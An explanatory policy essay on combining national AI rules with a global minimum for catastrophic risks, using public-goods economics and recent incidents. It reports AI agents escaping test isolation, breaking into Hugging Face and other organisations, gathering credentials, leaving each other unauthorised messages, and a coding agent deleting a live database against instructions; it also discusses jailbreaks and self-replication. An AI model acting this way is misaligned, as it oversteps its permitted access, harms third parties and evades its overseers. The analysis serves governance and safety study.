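# Combining local AI rules with a shared global goal of preventing threats to humanity

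## What a global framework with local rules means

A global framework with local rules governs artificial intelligence (AI) on two levels. Countries share the aim of preventing harm to humanity as a whole and accept a few duties that serve it, while each country writes its own laws for the risks it faces at home. Such proposals are meant to avoid both a single world rulebook, which would override national choices about matters such as speech and privacy, and unconnected national laws, under which the most permissive country could endanger all the others.

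Local rules are rules that a national, regional or sub-national authority makes to suit its own conditions, so European Union laws and California laws both count as local. The common minimum is the small set of duties that every participating country must enforce, whatever else its law says.

### One example on two levels

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal for international limits on AI, lists engineered pandemics and widespread disinformation in the same sentence. A two-level framework would put one under global rules and the other under local rules.

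Election deepfakes are a form of disinformation in which fabricated video or audio shows a candidate doing or saying things that never happened. One country might ban them in the weeks before a vote, another might require only a label, and a third might leave the matter to its courts because its constitution strongly protects political speech. Each choice has drawbacks, but they fall mostly on the voters whose own parliament made the choice, and those voters can change it. Deepfakes do cross borders, and foreign governments can commission them, so the problem is not purely domestic. But a country can still act against them through its own broadcasters, platforms and election officials without waiting for its neighbours to pass the same law.

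Suppose a model can guide a person with modest training through making a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. If one country lets a developer release that model without any check, a resulting outbreak can reach countries with strict laws as easily as countries with none. A spillover is a harm or benefit that one country's choices cause in another, and this one could be worldwide. A common minimum might require every participating country to make developers test for this ability before release, and to forbid the release of any model that has it until adequate safeguards are in place.

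Even then, national governments would handle enforcement. One country could give the testing to a state laboratory and treat violations as crimes, while another could license private testers and rely on fines. Either could also pass laws stricter than the common minimum. Rules would be divided between the local and global levels by risk, so a single product could fall under both. If a model could both imitate a candidate's voice and explain laboratory methods for making a pathogen, its developer would answer to local rules for the first ability and to the common minimum for the second.

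### Frontier AI and loss of control

Most proposals would apply the common minimum to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting speeches. This year's frontier model will soon be an ordinary one, which makes it hard for lawmakers to set a threshold, the measured level at which a duty begins to apply. A threshold can be based on the computing power used to train a model or on an ability the model shows in a test.

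*Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, an older proposal from the think tank CFG, suggested a threshold that would rise as the frontier moved. It started at 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. This number marked what CFG called the "unknown frontier", where nobody yet knew what models could do or how safe they were. Governments were to raise it once people considered models at that level safe.

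Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen even if the system has no hostile aims, or no aims of its own. For example, operators would have lost control of a system if it pursued an ordinary task in ways they never approved and they couldn't stop it.

Governments are particularly worried that using AI to build AI could lead to that situation. Companies already use AI to help build their next models. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne published a parliamentary exchange in which the prime minister read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute reported evidence that this use of AI is speeding up development, but called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could go on to build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as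 recursive self-improvement. If that happened, each new system could be harder for people to understand than the last, and they would have less time to find out what it does.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In July 2026 two leading developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had left test environments and entered other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems through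 internet access left open by mistake. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth case.

How close these events came to loss of control is debatable. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described the models at both companies as trying to finish their assigned tests, with no independent goals, and Anthropic likewise found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But OpenAI's fuller account, published a month after the Axios story, reported that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather credentials and access that might be useful to a whole group of agents. The incidents fall short of the full definition because staff at both companies could still shut the tests down once they understood what was happening. That took time at OpenAI, where agents started leaving one another unauthorised messages in May but the alert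 that led investigators to the intrusion did not come until 19 July.

Pressure for stronger AI rules was growing in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations by September, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026). That month, company heads raised the subject at the UN Security Council, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In June, OpenAI had asked for an international body that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, and Gizmodo noted a similar statement from Anthropic a week earlier. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" in the Prime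 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) and urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

### Treaties, soft law and national law

Governments can put such an agreement into several legal forms, and the choice decides who has to obey it.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. To consent, a government usually signs the treaty and the state later ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament. A treaty generally binds companies only indirectly, because each state must put its duties into domestic law. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols, which states can negotiate as knowledge improves.

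Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that guide conduct but are not legally binding. It is quicker to agree than binding law, and companies can take part directly. One example is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that the French presidency published on 9 November. Its supporters said that frontier models "transcend national borders" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They committed policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. A supporter that does nothing may damage its reputation, but no court can enforce the commitment.

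National law is binding, unlike soft law, but mostly within one country's territory. Burnham's announcement of 30 November includes both. The Prime Minister's Office wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety from the G20, the forum of large economies, whose agreements are not legally binding. It also plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require providers of essential services such as energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. British companies will have to obey the bill once Parliament passes it, but the compact would change what companies do only if governments or the companies themselves act on it.

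### Earlier statements of the idea

The idea of combining global and local rules is older than the incidents of 2026. An early version appeared in December 2023 in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed five principles for governing AI. One was that governance should be targeted, with separate modules for separate risks instead of one set of rules for everything. Another was that it should be impermeable, meaning easy to join, hard to leave and without gaps, because models are easy to copy and a single defection could let a dangerous one escape. Modular rules leave room for local differences, but a regime without gaps has to be the same everywhere. A framework that follows both principles therefore has to settle which risks need global rules and which can be left to local ones, and Bremmer and Suleyman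 did not specify this. Unlike most later proposals, theirs would have made companies parties to international agreements alongside states.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), a UN advisory body of experts serving in a personal capacity took a related position. They called national governments and regional organisations "crucial" but argued that AI also needs a global approach because its structure and uses cross borders. They expected much of the practical work to happen at national and regional level, and said the international policy dialogue they proposed would "not mean global governance of all aspects of AI".

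The two texts propose different global measures. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted compliance mechanisms that no country could evade. The UN experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and voluntary sharing of information about incidents. A state could take part in all of these without changing its laws. The General Assembly has since created a scientific panel of the kind the experts proposed.

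Later appeals brought binding limits back into the discussion. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for international red lines by the end of 2026, as Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. A year later, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They called for companies to test models before release and admit independent evaluators, for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

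### Three separate questions

Arguments about such a framework often conflate three questions: whether anyone can design it, whether it would work, and whether states would join. Each needs different evidence, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Designing the framework is a legal and engineering task, separate from whether governments like the result. It involves sorting the risks, wording the duties, setting thresholds and arranging verification, so that parties can check that the others are keeping the agreement. The speed of the technology makes this hard. By Bremmer and Suleyman's count, the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. At that rate, a treaty threshold set at a hundred times the computation of the largest current training run would be reached in two years, possibly before all the signatories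 had ratified the treaty. A workable design therefore needs a way to update its thresholds.

Even if states joined the framework and obeyed its rules, the agreed safeguards might not control more powerful AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on such systems.

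The July disclosures point to a more mundane weakness. Anthropic was running the kind of safety test that a common minimum might require. Its earliest incidents dated from April, but neither the company nor its testing contractor noticed the open internet connection until a review in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. A rule that only required testing would not have prevented this. The rule would also have to cover how developers contain and monitor the tests.

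Participation is a political question that depends above all on the United States and China, the two dominant developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says guardrails against loss of control require their support. Reuters, in the BNN Bloomberg story, described the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Neither was among the signatories of the September call when the President of the Republic of Finland published it. There is some movement. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worry about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

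A country may be absent from a global framework without having refused to join. When the United Nations experts examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN system, they found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. They treated this as a failure of representation because whole parts of the world had been left out.

Drafters can attract more signatories by keeping duties vague and inspection weak, but this makes the agreement less likely to prevent threats. A long list of members is therefore little evidence that an agreement works. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too great to ignore. The July incidents have not led to such progress so far. Leaders responded with the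 September call and the Paris declaration, but neither legally binds its signatories.

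## Which AI risks need common rules and which do not

A two-level framework has to assign each AI risk to local rules, the common minimum or both. Economists have long studied the similar problem of which jobs a national government should do and which it should leave to regions and towns. Their best-known result favours local government unless one place's choices affect another.

### The case for local rules

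The American economist Wallace Oates published that result, the decentralisation theorem, in 1972. It compares giving each locality the level of a public service that suits its residents best with giving every locality the same level. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, quotes Oates's conclusion that under local provision "the level of welfare will always be at least as high", and typically higher. The theorem assumes that central provision saves no money and that no locality's choice affects its neighbours.

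Suppose people in one country want a ban on election deepfakes for the last 10 days of a campaign, and people in another want 50 days. A uniform ban of 30 days would leave both countries 20 days away from what they want. Separate laws would give each country the ban it wants, and neither would lose anything as long as the fakes didn't spread across borders. If both countries wanted the same ban, a uniform rule would work equally well, which is why Oates wrote "at least".

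Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why a central government is unlikely to write a different rule for each place, though in principle it could. Central officials know less than local officials about what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment pushes them towards uniform rules. This lack of knowledge would be worse for a world body, which would need to understand the labour markets, languages and courts of nearly 200 countries.

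The theorem also assumes that governments serve their people's welfare, so it gives little reassurance to citizens whose own government uses AI against them. Oates treated the approach as a set of rough guidelines. The most useful one is to give each job to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs. That is usually the national government for deepfakes in a national election, but a pandemic affects the whole world, and no government covers that territory.

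### When harm crosses a border

Spillovers undermine the theorem because a government that answers only to its own people tends to ignore harm abroad. For example, if lax testing saves a country's developers $10 million a year but causes expected harm of $2 million at home and $50 million abroad, the country gains $8 million by staying lax. The world as a whole loses $42 million, and a common rule can prevent that loss.

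Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central rules. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, a paper on public spending, identifies an exception. Where places acting separately spend more than a central government would, larger spillovers let residents benefit more from their neighbours' spending. An AI equivalent might be a large country that tests every frontier model strictly and publishes the results, which smaller countries could use for free.

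Some political systems also handle spillovers without central provision. Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues examined education and health services in 135 countries over 30 years. Their results support the idea that elected local governments do best when national party leaders choose local candidates, because those leaders have to care about voters across the country. But no party chooses candidates for the governments of different countries, so states would have to create a similar incentive by agreement.

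Oates found little evidence for another common argument for central rules, that governments competing for investment will weaken their laws in a "race to the bottom". In the 1980s, the Reagan administration handed some environmental duties to the American states, and later studies found no decline in pollution-control spending or environmental quality. There were even some signs of a race to the top. This is a reason not to assume that AI developers' freedom to relocate will weaken every country's laws. Still, countries have no government above them that could step in, unlike the American states.

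A common minimum also restricts local choice less than the uniform rule in Oates's theorem, because it constrains only countries that would have chosen weaker rules. In the deepfake example, a minimum of 10 days would change nothing in either country.

### Three kinds of global public good

Protection against a worldwide disaster is a global public good. It benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it, and one country's safety doesn't use up another's. Economists expect such goods to be in short supply because each country can leave the effort to others. The severity of the shortage depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

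Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three possibilities. If the members of a group make efforts x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the amount of the good that everyone receives could be:

- the total effort, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the weakest member's effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- the single best effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ)

The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, since a tonne of emissions does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest member, because one country where it survives can reinfect the rest. Inventing a vaccine takes a single best effort. In a review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly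 (2009) describes the categories as a spectrum, from goods that need every country to goods that need only one.

Hirshleifer showed that the shortage is mildest for weakest-member goods and most severe for best-effort goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). Someone who slacks in a weakest-member group lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. When one good effort is enough, everybody can hope that somebody else will make it.

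Barrett was more hopeful about best-effort goods because countries differ so much. One rich country may gain more than the full cost of the good and be willing to pay for it alone. Barrett put polio vaccines in this group because the United States gained enough from them to do so. Vaccines for tropical diseases lack such a sponsor because rich countries gain little from them. AI safeguards could be neglected for the same reason if they mainly protect speakers of languages that few rich customers use.

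Barrett's book adds two categories: coordination on a common standard, and mutual restraint, where countries provide the good by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, used the scheme to analyse a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of making such AI safe as a single best effort, which some country would probably attempt. It classed refraining from a race, or from seizing the benefits for one country, as mutual restraint, which would be much harder to secure. The two are linked because a safety method protects people only if developers take the time to use it.

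### Where the main AI risks belong

The table sorts seven risks by who would bear the harm and by what protection depends on.

| Risk | Who bears the harm | What protection depends on | Main level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Possibly everyone | Weakest member for containment, best effort for safety methods | Common minimum |
| Theft of models | Anyone the thief or a later user targets | Weakest member: the least secure copy | Common minimum |
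| Engineered pathogens | Possibly everyone | Weakest member for prevention, best effort for vaccines | Common minimum |
| Cyberattack | Owners and users of computer systems in many countries | Mostly total effort | Both |
| Job loss | Mostly workers in the country concerned | National taxes, training and welfare | Local |
| Discrimination | People whom a system treats unfairly | National law and courts | Local |
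| Deepfakes | Mostly voters and victims in one country | National law, with help from platforms | Local |

For every risk assigned to the common minimum, one careless country can undo the work of the others. A stolen model is equally capable whichever laboratory it came from, so thieves can target the one with the poorest security. Barrett classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-member good, and expected countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit from preventing an attack, and it can't rely on the others to do their part.

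*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) places parts of AI safety in each of the three categories. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring depend on the weakest member, so every country that develops or uses AI would need them. Common standards for assessing safety depend on total effort and need wide participation, partly to stop developers from moving to places with lighter rules. A breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified, would depend on the single best effort, and every country could then use it.

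Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Most defence depends on total effort, because each secured network leaves attackers with fewer targets, and a careless clinic doesn't usually expose hospitals in other countries. But much of the world runs the same software, so one team can protect users everywhere by repairing a flaw in it, and one developer can endanger them all by releasing a powerful hacking model without safeguards. National law can handle the security of local networks, but the common minimum should cover the release of such models.

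Job loss can be severe without needing a global rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international forum based in Beijing, cites a Bank of Korea finding that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, though the bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes. Whatever the cause, the main remedies are taxes, training and welfare, which Korean voters control and other countries would design differently. AI can also destroy jobs abroad, as trade does, but the affected country's government can still support its workers.

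Discrimination is local in the economic sense, since a biased hiring program harms the people who apply for the job. Some supporters of global rules would object that discrimination is wrong everywhere, but that argument rests on human rights and doesn't depend on spillovers. Anomaly criticised Barrett for calling the protection of human rights a global public good, arguing that outcomes people everywhere want are different from outcomes a moral theory recommends. Countries can still agree on a treaty against biased AI, but they would need to justify it on moral grounds.

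The World Internet Conference sorts risks differently, by urgency and by how far the consequences might spread. Its 2026 report finds the strongest evidence of present harm in fraud and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems. It describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, and the evidence it finds for them comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. This ranking helps a government decide what to do first, but it doesn't determine who should make the rules, because good national policing may be enough for a common harm while a rare one may need every country's cooperation.

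### Ten hosts of frontier AI

A hypothetical example shows how much the weakest member can matter. Suppose ten countries host frontier AI developers, and each country has a 1% chance per year of causing a worldwide disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten get through a year safely is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%.

Now suppose nine host countries cut their annual risk to 0.1%, while the tenth relaxes its rules to attract developers and its risk rises to 5%. The total annual risk is 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95), or about 5.9%, which makes the chance of at least one disaster over a decade about 45%. Even if the other nine eliminated their risk, the total would still be 5% a year. If all ten reach 0.1%, the total falls to about 1% a year, or about 9.5% over a decade.

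The efforts of the other nine hosts still count in this example, so it is not a pure weakest-member case. If the tenth host had stayed at 1%, the others' improvements would have cut the total from 9.6% to about 1.9%. An agreement can therefore remove most of the danger even if one host refuses to join, provided that host doesn't become much more dangerous in response. Oates's evidence on competition between the American states suggests that such a response is possible but far from certain.

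Independence means that a disaster in one host country makes a disaster in another neither more nor less likely. In practice, developers may share suppliers, safety methods and blind spots. If all ten hosts had the same flaw and always failed together, a 1% risk in each would mean a total risk of 1%, although the failure would be harder to contain. The assumption matters much less with the lax host, because the total must lie between that host's 5% and the sum of all ten risks, 5.9%.

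Helping the weakest member may therefore be the best use of money. Bringing the tenth host from 5% to 1% would reduce the total by about four percentage points, while the other nine together could remove less than one more. Smallpox offers a precedent. Barrett noted that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and that about $98 million in international assistance helped to eradicate it. He estimated that the benefits of eradication were worth 459 times that sum.

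The actual number of hosts is currently small. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the group of hosts much larger. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which also noted that users can remove the safeguards from such models.

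If a hundred independent holders of a dangerous model each had a yearly risk of 0.1%, their combined risk would be about 9.5% a year, almost the same as for the original ten hosts. No government can recall a model once people have copied it, so a common minimum has to take effect before release. Open models lag behind closed ones by some months, which gives defenders time to prepare, but only if somebody tests the closed models and shares the results.

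Even with ten careful hosts, a risk of 1% a year remains, so countries also need to plan for failure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect such planning. Readiness is a public good, because many people benefit from it while a few organisations pay for standby staff or slower releases. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specific emergencies, so each would know in advance what the others intended to do.

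### Fraud from abroad and AI in critical infrastructure

Some AI risks don't clearly belong under either local or common rules. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and obtain money, account access or sensitive information. The victim and the bank may be in one country and the caller in another. A country can require its banks to delay suspicious payments and its phone companies to block calls that show false numbers, but it can't imprison a caller who is abroad.

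The victim's country most needs help tracing and arresting the caller, which another government can give whatever its own rules on synthetic voices. For harms that are urgent but fairly localised, the World Internet Conference recommends quick reporting and coordination among platforms and institutions. Fraud therefore calls for local rules plus police cooperation. A country that shelters fraudsters makes that cooperation less effective, but banks and phone companies elsewhere can still block many of the attempts, whereas other countries would have no similar protection against a pandemic.

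Whether AI risks to critical infrastructure need common rules depends on which part fails. In July 2025, an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause changes. This mainly harmed one customer, and the platform responded by separating test databases from live ones. If a similar agent disrupted a hospital, the regulator that licenses the hospital could set rules on permissions and backups without consulting other countries.

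The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a few providers of specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models. The failure of one could disrupt banks in many countries at once, and perhaps no national regulator can inspect the whole supply chain. Countries could leave a hospital's or bank's use of AI to local rules and agree separately on tests and incident reports for the largest suppliers. A long banking outage would be very damaging, but people could recover from it, so the agreement could be regional or take the form of a protocol. The common minimum can then cover only harms that could be both worldwide and very hard to reverse. That limit depends on how states word the shared goal.

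### Present harms and threats to humanity

Many critics think that talk of human extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This objection is especially strong in poorer countries, where ministries have few specialists and every official who negotiates about hypothetical superintelligence has less time for fraud, unsafe medical software or lost jobs. A study by Heather Baser, published in 2006 by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to negotiate on global public goods or to carry out the results. The World Internet Conference's 2026 assessment of 24 countries found that high-income countries were better prepared overall to govern frontier AI.

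Common rules also raise questions of fairness. Blomquist and colleagues report concerns that safety requirements could slow poorer countries' access to AI and the growth it might bring. They also describe criticism that powerful states use climate agreements to impose uniform duties for a problem those states largely created. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but not the same ones.

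In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) argues for a treaty limited to preventing catastrophe, while accepting that a focus on existential risk may be a distraction. Its members would set up oversight of the most advanced AI, basic safety requirements and a crisis response. They would leave out labour markets and civil freedoms because countries with different political values will want different solutions. They could add optional protocols on other subjects later. A country worried mainly about jobs or fraud would keep full control of its laws on both.

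This reply answers the legal part of the objection better than the practical part. A narrow treaty doesn't stop a poor country from legislating on present harms, but it may absorb scarce money and expertise. The burden would be small if duties fell mainly on the few countries that host frontier developers, but much larger if every country that uses AI needed its own monitoring system, as the weakest-member argument of Blomquist and colleagues implies. In that case, wealthier states would have a strong reason to pay, as they did for smallpox. Bayer's proposal also has a drawback for people living under repressive governments, because the treaty would not mention human rights.

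The two sets of priorities can support each other. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety began with national or local rules and developed into international standards. An office that learns to investigate AI fraud and medical errors could also report signs of a more dangerous model. However, the older systems improved after accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Mengesha warns that learning from accidents becomes unacceptable as the possible damage grows and the time to respond shrinks. Tests before release are therefore still necessary, even though work on present harms can build the institutions.

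### Can local rules contain any serious AI risk?

Other critics think a two-level framework leaves too much to individual countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that AI is inherently cross-border because data, algorithms and models move between countries, so national measures cannot easily constrain it and no country can escape its effects. On this view, even deepfakes and discrimination need global rules, because a small state has little power over a foreign company that trains its model abroad and serves millions of users elsewhere.

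The report supports its case with a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. This is weak evidence. The same organisation's 2026 report, using the same OECD monitor of media coverage, put the 2024 figure at about 2,700 and cautioned that changes in media coverage and collection methods can affect the totals. Even an accurate count would not show whether national law had failed, because domestic and cross-border incidents are counted the same way.

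The case for common rules is strongest where harm can spread before the affected country can act, as with an engineered pathogen or an AI system that has escaped control. A two-level framework already assigns those risks to the common minimum. The case is weaker where the harm depends on someone the country can act against. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake video falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The platform removed it under its own rules after people reported it. This did not require a global AI law, but Ireland did rely on a private company's cooperation.

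Small states can reduce that dependence by acting together. A regional group with a large combined market can set conditions that a foreign company would ignore if they came from a single country. Each country also decides how its own institutions use AI. It may be unable to make a foreign developer retrain a biased model, but it can bar its banks, employers and public offices from using the model for decisions about people.

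## Turning the shared goal into rules that can be applied

Almost any government could promise to prevent threats to humanity, because the promise doesn't commit it to anything specific. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that helps chemists design medicines, and its testers estimate that the model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one in 100,000. The promise leaves open whether this added risk is a threat to humanity, whether new medicines could justify it, and whose estimate counts, so two honest regulators could read the same file and reach opposite decisions.

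Restricting the goal to harms that are both worldwide and very hard to reverse removes many disputes, but developers still need to know in advance what is prohibited, and someone needs the authority to decide whether they have done it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Governments can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Some people want to protect endangered species for their own sake, others for religious reasons or for the medicines that wild plants might yield, but they can all support the same law.

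Governments can accept the same rule without persuading each other of their reasons for it. For example, three governments might all ban developers from letting an AI system copy itself onto other computers without human permission. One might fear that people could lose control of AI, a second might worry about escaped copies attacking its banks, and a third might object to any powerful system that the state can't supervise.

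The philosopher John Rawls set a higher standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies each find moral reasons in their own beliefs to support the same political principles. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce, such as a treaty between rival states, that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. A country that accepts limits on AI because its rivals are ahead may drop them once it takes the lead, while a country that thinks nobody should gamble with human survival still has a reason to keep them.

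Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who live under the same courts. Countries don't, so the drafters of an AI agreement should probably expect a truce at first and include checks suited to one.

When governments agree on a rule for different reasons, the agreement tends to fail when a new case comes up. Suppose an AI agent starts fifty copies of itself on its developer's own servers to finish a job faster, under a general permission that a manager signed months earlier. A government that fears loss of control would probably call this a violation, while one that cares about state supervision might not mind, because the company still answers to it. If the text of the rule doesn't settle the matter, they have to argue from their reasons, which differ. Sometimes governments can't agree on a rule at all. A country that sees freely downloadable models as its best chance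 of technological independence may reject any ban on releasing them, however the others justify it.

Sunstein also described the reverse, where people agree on an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires. Many constitutions contain such principles, and national courts work out their meaning over time. "Prevent threats to humanity" is equally abstract, but no court has the authority to interpret it for every country. The drafters therefore have to settle more of its meaning in advance.

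### Banning outcomes, banning conduct and setting thresholds

A common minimum can forbid a result, forbid an act or attach duties to a measured level.

| Wording | Example | Who decides that someone has crossed the line | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an outcome | No AI system may help to cause a mass-casualty attack | A court or inquiry, usually after the harm | Usage records and proof that the AI made a difference |
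| Ban on conduct | No developer may let a system copy itself without permission | A regulator, before or after release | System logs, network records and tests |
| Duties at a threshold | Developers must submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for testing | An inspector who checks the developer's figures | Records of chips and training time |

A ban on an outcome is the easiest rule to agree on, and it doesn't become outdated, since a pandemic is equally bad whatever technology helped to cause it. It also leaves countries free to choose their own precautions. Its weakness is that penalties come only after the harm has happened. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and criminal penalties can't deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of control.

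Nuclear regulators deal with this problem by expressing the outcome as a probability. Before a plant opens, its operator has to show that the chance of a serious failure is extremely low. The OECD.AI article proposes the same requirement for AI developers, and acknowledges that many of them probably couldn't meet it. Nobody understands the inner workings of large language models well enough to give such a guarantee, and users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Applied strictly, the requirement could keep most frontier models off the market. Its supporters would accept this, because they think the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs and not on what developers can achieve. A government that wants rapid development would see the requirement as effectively a moratorium.

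A ban can apply to how people use AI or to what AI systems do. If a country prohibits using AI for mass surveillance, a person breaks the rule by using a system that way. If it prohibits AI systems from carrying out mass surveillance, developers have to build systems that refuse even when a user orders it.

Some behaviours are much easier to define than others. An AI system copying itself is an identifiable action, but "power-seeking" could include obtaining extra computing power for a harmless task. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests that policymakers and experts identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

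Small differences in wording can change what a ban covers. One example on the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This would cover a system that could copy itself but never has, which may include many agents that can operate a computer and reach their own files. A ban on the act would apply only after a system had copied or significantly improved itself. Under either version, a company executive could legally authorise recursive self-improvement, so a common minimum would also have to specify who can give permission.

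Conduct leaves evidence, but somebody has to look for it, as the incidents disclosed in July showed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists from China and Western countries, puts the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These are very different standards. A test shows that a system didn't copy itself in the situations the testers tried, while a proof would cover every situation that fits its assumptions.

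A threshold doesn't forbid anything by itself, which may make it acceptable to governments that would refuse an outright ban.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists 70 organisations and nine former heads of state or ministers among the first supporters. The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and one Chinese model developer, Z.ai. Transformer noted at the launch that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed.

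The signatories asked governments to have "clear and verifiable" red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They listed the risks that worried them but did not specify any red lines. The campaign gives ten examples on its website, from keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions to banning systems that people can't shut down, but does not endorse any of them.

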